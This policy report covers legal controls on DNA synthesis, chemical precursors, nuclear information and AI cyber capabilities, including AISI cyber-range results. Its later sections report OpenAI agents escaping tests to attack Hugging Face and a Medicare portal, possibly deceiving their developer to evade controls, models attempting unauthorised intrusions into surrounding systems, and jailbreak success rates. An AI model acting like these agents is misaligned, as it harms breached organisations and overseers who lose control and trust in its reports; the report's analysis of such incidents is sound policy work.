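A country without an AI law can still make these weapons harder to build by restricting access to pathogens, chemicals and fissile material. It can do this however capable AI models become, and a chatbot's advice is of little use to someone who cannot get the materials. The United States also guards information about nuclear weapon designs. These controls work even against someone using a downloaded model, whose developer can no longer repair its safeguards or see what people ask it. But controls on materials depend on the materials staying hard to get, and synthetic DNA has become steadily easier to buy.

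### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

American laboratories must register with the government before keeping the most dangerous pathogens, and Britain has similar rules. These laws were a stronger barrier when a virus could come only from nature or another laboratory. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biologists now order DNA online or print a chosen sequence in their own laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser.

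A supplier that screens an order first compares the DNA sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory that has studied a virus for years can usually explain why it needs one of the virus's genes. The supplier should refuse a new customer who has no laboratory and no convincing explanation.

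Many companies screen DNA orders voluntarily under a common protocol from an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes the weakness of this arrangement in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a competitor that doesn't screen may win the order. Gammack and other suppliers have therefore asked the government to regulate them, which companies rarely do.

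Some AI-designed sequences also got past the screening software in computer tests published in October 2025. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies had issued fixes by then.

The rules on screening differ mainly in whether anyone has to follow them:

| Rule | Whom it covers | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
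| US framework, April 2024 | Scientists with federal life-science funding | Funding condition | Replaced in November 2026 |
| US national policy, November 2026 | The same scientists, and suppliers that want their custom | Funding condition | In full force from October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All suppliers that sell to American customers | Would be a duty | Not passed |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers and buyers | Choice | Government plans to legislate |
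| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers of high-risk products and benchtop machines | Would be a duty | Proposal |

### The American funding condition

President Biden called for the first of these rules in Executive Order 14110, and the White House science office released it on 29 April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone who took federal money for life-science research had to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. Each funding agency then had to apply this condition to its grants, as the Department of Energy did in *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

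Suppliers to federally funded scientists had to comply with the screening framework from 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains how the replacement works in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

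Federally funded scientists may buy only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified;
- check who its customers are;
- report flagged orders it cannot resolve;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The screening software must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier that wants to keep a customer can't ignore a warning. A benchtop machine must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. NIST will now test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

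For those it covers, this condition could carry heavier penalties than many statutes. One researcher's violation can immediately cost the whole institution its funding and bar it from federal money for up to five years. Someone who falsely claims to comply may also be sued under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university with $500 million a year in federal grants could lose far more than the $3 million that New York can demand from an AI developer that repeatedly breaks its safety plan.

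The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek a federal grant. It affects private buyers only if their suppliers decide to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes that suppliers will do so, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. A large supplier may well find it simpler to use one procedure for all its orders. But NTI notes that nothing requires this, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

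The policy also depends on NIST, which must write the standards and test the products in less than a year. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that the money is assured. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned that the rule on benchtop machines covers only new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but it doesn't require them to. A later president can change the policy without a vote in Congress, as with Executive Order 14110.

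A separate White House policy of July 2026 covers dangerous experiments themselves. It treats some research as too risky to pursue and holds scientists, institutions and funders accountable for assessing and reporting the risks of the rest, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy could stop a reckless experiment in a university, but it does little to stop someone working in secret.

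### Bills to make screening a duty

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, would cover customers that the funding condition misses. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would give NIST a testing centre for biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill covers every supplier selling to American customers and provides for audits and adversarial tests.

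A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce both bills in the new Congress. NTI also recommends that the Commerce Department issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years.

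The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for mandatory screening, alongside Nobel laureates, former officials and American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI developers have an obvious interest in a safeguard that another industry would operate and pay for. DNA screening is still useful, because a model's filters sometimes fail and screening gives a second chance to stop the same person. But if developers offered it as a substitute for testing their own models, that would be a reason to reject the idea.

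The main burden falls on honest scientists, who would wait longer for some orders and pay somewhat more. A strict American rule could also push customers towards foreign suppliers that screen orders less strictly. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may instead adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This seems likely for large companies but not for small ones that sell only at home. Customers can also easily avoid a state law by ordering from another state, which is why Gammack prefers a national law to a California bill with similar aims.

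### Britain and the European Union

The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, asking suppliers to check sequences and customers, and buyers to use suppliers that do so. It plans to require screening by law, but until Parliament acts, a British supplier that skips the checks would commit an offence only if it knowingly helped someone make a weapon. A supplier that never asks what an order is for is unlikely to know that it is helping.

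The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) proposes a common EU screening rule because national rules differ or don't exist. The Commission argues that this raises costs for companies operating in several countries, puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage and weakens prevention. Suppliers of "biotechnology products of concern" would have to verify who their customers are and why they need the products, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act Proposal* (2026). White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains that the duties would extend to benchtop machines, and that a new biosecurity advisory group would monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

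That last point could help with models that write only genetic sequences, which the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models don't cover. The advisory group could not impose duties on these models' developers, but it could warn officials. Screening would apply to the DNA regardless of which model designed it.

The proposal is still some way from becoming law. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reports that the member states' ministers agreed on a position on the companion directive in June 2026, but the screening rules are in the main regulation, which an Austrian parliamentary committee was still debating in October. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that all parties welcomed the regulation's aims, although Austria's federal states warned against giving the Commission ever more powers. Most of the Act is about making European biotechnology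 more competitive, so disputes over clinical trials or funding could also delay the screening rules.

Suppose a small private company orders a gene from a dangerous virus and gives no good reason. A careful supplier would refuse the order in any of these places. If the supplier doesn't screen, the sale is lawful in the United States because the company has no federal grant. It is also lawful in Britain and in any EU country without its own screening rule. Under S. 3741 or the proposed Biotech Act, the supplier would break the law by not screening, even if the customer turned out to be harmless.

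Screening may not remain the best control. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, a funder that has championed screening for years, accept that technical change could make it less robust than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio is starting to fund safeguards for contract laboratories and live pathogens as well. A statute should leave the technical standard for screening to an agency, as with computing thresholds, because both may have to change.

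### Chemical lists and licences

Governments have controlled the ingredients of chemical weapons for much longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals that most concern its members into three lists, called schedules:

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals that countries have used as weapons or could easily turn into them, and that have few or no peaceful uses. Nerve agents are the best-known examples. A country may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, for research, medicine or protection against attack.
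- Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but also have some industrial uses.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities and that could still be used to make a weapon, or as one.

Members must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can visit them. The treaty also restricts trade with the few countries outside it. Each member has to write these rules into its own law, so a company that makes a Schedule 1 chemical without permission commits an offence under national law. Members can also add chemicals to the lists, as they did in 2019 with the Novichok family of nerve agents, after an attack with one of them in the English city of Salisbury.

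Governments require licences for many precursors, the ingredients used to make weapons. More than 40 governments coordinate their export licences through the informal Australia Group, so that a buyer refused in one country cannot simply try another. Some countries also control domestic sales. In Britain, members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons and ingredients for explosives, and sellers must report suspicious purchases.

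Even a control required by law can lapse. A US programme used to require chemical plants with especially dangerous stocks to protect those stocks from theft and check staff for links to terrorism. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023 without any official having to decide that the danger had passed, and had not renewed it two years later.

AI makes the lists somewhat less effective, because a model that designs medicines can also generate designs for toxic molecules that are not on them. The treaty's ban still covers these molecules because it depends on a chemical's purpose. But a supplier usually checks an order against a list and cannot see what the customer intends. If the supplier fills the order, the customer would still have to make the substance.

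The OPCW has studied these questions but has no power over AI developers. It held an AI conference in Morocco in October 2024, and its scientific advisers set up a working group on the subject in 2025. It has also supported research on using AI for its own work, such as analysing samples. Its member states could tighten controls on chemicals in response to its advice, but any duty to test an AI model would have to come from their national laws.

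### Why AI policies add little on chemistry

Most AI laws and commitments mention chemical weapons only in a list with biological and nuclear ones. One explanation is that controls already exist, and legislators can reasonably think that a person with a chatbot still faces the same licences and inspections. Another is that chemical weapons, unlike some diseases, do not spread from person to person, so the worst chemical attack would be much less harmful than the worst biological one.

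These are reasons to put biology first, but they don't justify ignoring chemistry. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. A similar attack would probably exceed the threshold of 50 dead or seriously injured in the laws of New York and Illinois. The sect had money and trained chemists but still made impure sarin. A model that could replace some of that expertise would matter even if it never increased the largest possible death toll.

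The weakest point is the measurement of chemical risk. OpenAI judges it from biological test results, so it could miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology. None of the main laws requires a separate chemical test, and Anthropic's draft federal bill leaves chemical weapons out of the dangers that could justify stopping a model.

Officials could improve this without a new statute. Government testers in Britain and the United States already ask models about chemistry, and both countries have defence laboratories whose staff could judge the answers. If the testers publicly committed to reporting chemical results separately, comparing them with the biological score would at least show whether that score is a fair substitute.

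### Fissile material and secret designs

Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and an AI model cannot supply either. Countries that have promised not to build such weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare the countries' records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved material between visits. Exporting countries require licenses to export the equipment for making the material, and a separate convention requires governments to protect the material from theft.

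These controls work best against a small group, which would be very unlikely to build an enrichment plant unnoticed. They are weaker against a government that expels inspectors or never let them into every site. A rule on chatbots would also do little to stop such a government, because a state can train its own model or download one. Diplomacy, sanctions and inspections remain the main tools for dealing with such governments.

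Controls on information come second to controls on materials, but American law is unusually strict about nuclear information. Most government secrets are secret because an official has classified them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead automatically restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some data on producing nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is Restricted Data from the moment it exists. The US government holds that this includes information a private person works out without seeing a classified document.

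A chatbot could therefore produce secret information that nobody had leaked to it. If it combined public physics into part of a working nuclear weapon design, its answer might be Restricted Data. No comparable American law makes a method for growing a virus secret.

It is unclear how far the nuclear rule would hold up in court. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, written mostly from public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the law could stop someone from publishing a secret they had worked out independently. An AI developer could argue that its model's answers are protected speech, and the government would reply that a working weapon design is not a contribution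 to public debate.

The criminal penalties apply to people who pass on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help another country, or with reason to believe it will do either. A developer that didn't know what its model could produce would probably not face these penalties. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure, which would be more useful against a model already on sale.

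The law also creates a problem for honest developers. Most of their staff lack security clearances, so they can't tell which answers are secret. If they wrote a realistic test and marked the answers, they might create Restricted Data themselves, so only the government can write and mark such tests properly.

### The nuclear query classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 the NNSA and Anthropic announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones.

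Because NNSA could not hand over its secrets as examples, its experts gave Anthropic a set of signs that distinguish a dangerous question from an ordinary one on a topic such as reactors, cancer treatment or history. Anthropic used these signs to generate artificial conversations of both kinds and trained the classifier on them. NNSA then checked the classifier. In preliminary tests it sorted about 96% of conversations correctly, and Anthropic began using it on real conversations.

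A classifier's score of 96% on artificial examples is a poor guide to how many of its alarms will be real. Suppose that a million people ask about nuclear subjects in a month and 50 of them want help with a weapon. A classifier that flags 95% of dangerous conversations and 1% of harmless ones would catch about 47 of the 50, but it would also flag roughly 10,000 harmless users, such as students, engineers and novelists. Someone has to review the alarms, or the company needs other evidence to narrow them down. Automatically blocking everyone flagged would be quicker, but it would block about 200 harmless users for each dangerous one.

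The project shows how a government can use secret knowledge to improve a safeguard without revealing that knowledge, and the same method might work for biology or chemistry. But participation is voluntary. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor any state law requires other developers to install such a classifier, and Anthropic could stop using its own. The classifier also cannot help with models that people run on their own computers, because nobody else sees those conversations. This matters less for nuclear weapons than for biology, because the user would still need to obtain plutonium.

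### Human control of nuclear launch

The risk that AI helps someone build a nuclear weapon is separate from the risk of giving AI a part in deciding whether to use one. The second risk concerns the armed forces of the nine countries that already have nuclear weapons. Neither testing whether commercial models help people build weapons nor controlling nuclear material would reduce it.

Armies are understandably interested in using AI to detect nuclear attacks. It could sort radar and satellite data faster than people can, and might recognise false alarms that a tired officer would believe. But a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning. If a system wrongly reports an attack with great confidence, the president may have no time to question it and could approve a launch based on the system's report alone.

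In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to involve so few missiles. His superiors might not have launched even if he had reported an attack, but the episode shows why people want someone in the process who can question a machine's warning.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The understanding that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 is broader, because it concerns military decisions in general. Both are political statements with no provision for inspections, and either government could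 abandon its promise without breaking a treaty.

The Lima statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, leaving each country free to use AI in the warnings and advice that reach its leader. A stricter rule would have to specify how much of that information people must check. Compliance would be hard to verify, because no nuclear power would readily let a rival examine its command software.

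Congress has put part of the principle into law. The annual defence act passed in December 2024 states as American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This is stronger than a speech because Congress would have to change the law to remove it, but it carries no penalty. A bill proposed in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, would have gone further by barring federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress can enforce a spending ban more easily because it controls the budget. Neither measure limits the president's power to order a launch without anyone else's consent.

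In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain and asked countries for their views. A year later it adopted one on the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. More than 110 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia, which have most of the world's nuclear warheads, voted against. General Assembly resolutions do not bind members, and most of the countries that supported this one have no nuclear weapons.

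## Offensive cyber capabilities

Controls on materials, such as locking up ingredients or asking suppliers to refuse orders, do little against cyber attacks, because an attacker needs only a computer, an internet connection and enough skill. An AI model can also run the attack itself, rather than only give advice.

A model that finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's software has completed the first step of both an attack and a repair. Very few people have a legitimate need for help making a nerve agent, whereas thousands of engineers look for software flaws every day. A developer that removed its models' ability to find flaws would also take that help away from those engineers.

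The usual remedy for a software flaw is a patch, an update that closes it. Programmers can often write one within days, but it protects only the computers whose owners install it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claimed in November 2026 that the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Such averages depend heavily on which flaws are counted, but if he is even roughly right, rules that give people several days to react may be too slow.

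### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI, the British testing institute, tests AI models on simulated networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A full takeover takes 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial plants. Zero Energy, the hardest, has much better defences.

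| Range | Model | Results published | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
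| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The range also had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

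Zero Energy was meant to be a fairer test. Its designers did not plant a route through the network, so the models had to find their own. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, which is unlikely to deter a criminal. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its reliability remains somewhat uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to about 74%.

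The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI disabled the models' safeguards, that one standard Windows protection was off, and that nobody was watching the network for intruders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though it gave them no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

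AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, almost a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Estimates at the high end are uncertain because only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

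### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it gave the model that rating. The level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves. It also covers models that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

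Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known security flaws. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unreported flaws during the test. Experts also had it attack a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and both attacks succeeded. OpenAI evaluated its own model, but AISI's December results are consistent with its findings.

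Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Requiring safeguards during development is sensible for cyber, where a model can do damage from inside the laboratory.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on other filters to catch these. OpenAI also tested whether the models would break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But in a different simulation, published by AISI on 28 September, Astra made unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier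 OpenAI models. A model that behaves well in a test based on a past incident may therefore still misbehave in other situations.

### What cybersecurity law requires

Most cybersecurity rules cover the organisations that run computer systems or make the software on them:

| Measure | Who must act | First deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directives under Executive Order 14409 | Civilian federal agencies | Depends on the directive | Binding on agencies only |
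| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | Reporting duty since September 2026 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident | Applies through national laws |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and large IT suppliers | 24 hours | Not passed |
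| Chinese vulnerability rules of 2021 | Makers of network products | 48 hours after learning of a flaw | In force |
| Five Eyes warning, June 2026 | No one | None | Advice |

In Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, President Trump directed the attorney general to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. This was already a federal crime in the United States, and the section creates no new offence. Prosecutors still have to identify the attacker and get them into an American court. The section is also of little use when an AI agent breaks in without being told to.

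The order's other cyber provisions are about defence. CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw or disconnect a system, and can issue emergency directives when the threat is urgent. Section 2 gave it 30 days to issue further binding directives on defending federal systems. Private hospitals and power companies do not have to follow these directives, but they can voluntarily join the new clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury set up the clearinghouse to stop companies from duplicating each other's searches and to decide which patches matter most, which could help when models report flaws faster than programmers can fix them.

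The European Union puts duties on private companies. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must follow its 24-hour warning with a fuller report within 72 hours. From December 2027 it must also design its products securely and supply updates, or face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The NIS2 Directive sets the same two deadlines for operators that suffer a significant incident, and requires a final report after a month. Both laws apply whether or not the attacker used AI, so they don't go out of date when models improve.

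Britain's current rules, from 2018, give operators of essential services 72 hours to report an incident. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and cover more companies. Any delay matters because attacks are already happening. Engadget mentions in its article on the December test that some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days after an AI-powered hack.

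China requires manufacturers to report security flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, usually before a fix exists. The rules also forbid publishing details early or sharing them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. This lets officials coordinate repairs quickly, but researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that the reports also reach China's state security ministry, which could exploit a flaw before the patch is ready. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for use in their own operations, but no US law requires every manufacturer to report the flaws it finds. As AI models find more flaws, the Chinese government will receive more reports.

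In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI was shrinking the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. Defence Connect's *AI is 'rapidly transforming' cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* lists five steps they urged organisations to take: cut unnecessary connections, patch faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for incidents. RIMPA (2026), an Australian association for records managers, adds that boards should check that their defences work under real conditions instead of assuming that they do. This advice is good but not legally binding.

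The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* tells boards to accept that a rushed or faulty patch will sometimes take public services offline briefly.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days during a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. It announced this the next day.

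The duties to notify fell mainly on Hugging Face. American state laws and European data protection law require companies to report breaches that expose personal data, and European law gives them 72 hours to tell the regulator. Legislators put this duty on the breached company because attackers are normally criminals who would never report themselves. This case was unusual because the software that carried out the attack belonged to OpenAI, a lawful company.

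Probably no frontier AI statute then in force required OpenAI to report the incident. California's law had applied since January, but nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The state could still try to argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. OpenAI had signed the European code of practice, but the Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until August, and the two sides still dispute whether those duties cover tests. OpenAI announced the incident two weeks before California's 15-day reporting deadline would have expired.

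California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, based his November lawsuit on older state laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. According to IBTimes UK, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not cyber attacks. Because it comes from OpenAI's own reports, a company that searched its records less carefully would have reported fewer incidents.

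### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending had already entered a government website in June. The site publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agent retrieved some data that was not public. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

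| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |

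OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of past runs, which partly explains why the discovery took 54 days. The company then took another 29 days to alert the government, which is harder to excuse, and it did so through an email address meant for tips from the public. The government was also slow, because nobody read the email for almost 36 hours and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

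OpenAI had no deadline for reporting the breach. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that the decision to notify was theirs. HeadTopics says the breach broke no current law. The federal police did not test that view, saying they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor.

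OpenAI apologised in late September. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October without the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

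Officials carried out a separate rapid review, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. He promised a regulator that could test models and impose significant penalties. The review also recommended that officials consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious misconduct by its models. This is a large change from a year earlier, when Australia decided to rely on existing laws.

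So far these are only plans. The recommendation on reporting is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the document sets no rule or starting date. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. It has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

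### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC's October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic were each more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget, citing an unnamed source, reports that the agency also plans to question senior executives and to send demands to other AI companies later.

A subpoena forces a company to hand over documents, but it is not an accusation. The FTC can ask for records that neither company had promised to publish, a power that no voluntary accord provides. However, deception law protects customers, not outsiders such as Hugging Face. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget considers more interested in American leadership of the industry than in regulating it.

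### If the same thing happened in 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 an OpenAI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, and nobody is hurt.

The break-in alone would probably not trigger the reporting duties in New York and Illinois, for the same reason as in California. The states' best argument would again be that the agent had deceived OpenAI, for instance to disable monitoring. In New York, OpenAI would also have to follow its published plan for managing the risks of internal use.

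Under the European code, OpenAI would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, even if nobody was hurt. The Commission could now impose fines, but OpenAI could still argue that the AI Act does not cover a model that is being tested.

Other companies would have duties under Europe's cybersecurity laws. A European cloud provider that suffered the break-in might have to report it within 24 hours under NIS2. If the agent had exploited an unknown flaw, the software's maker might also have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act. But the Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without permission, and a lawyer could argue that an agent trying to get a high test score is not malicious. Exempting the maker for that reason would be odd, since the flaw is just as dangerous.

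If a five-day deadline had applied in the Medicare case, it would have started on 12 August and expired on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because the time limit starts only when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The report would also have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. None of the three AI laws seems to require the developer to warn the organisation its agent broke into, even though that organisation has to fix the vulnerability. Australian legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring the company to notify the victim directly and giving it a contact address that is monitored at weekends.

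### Who should have the strongest models?

OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The US government has also pressed for limited releases, most forcefully with its June export order. Supporters of such limits want to keep a powerful tool from criminals and hostile states while defenders use it to repair their systems.

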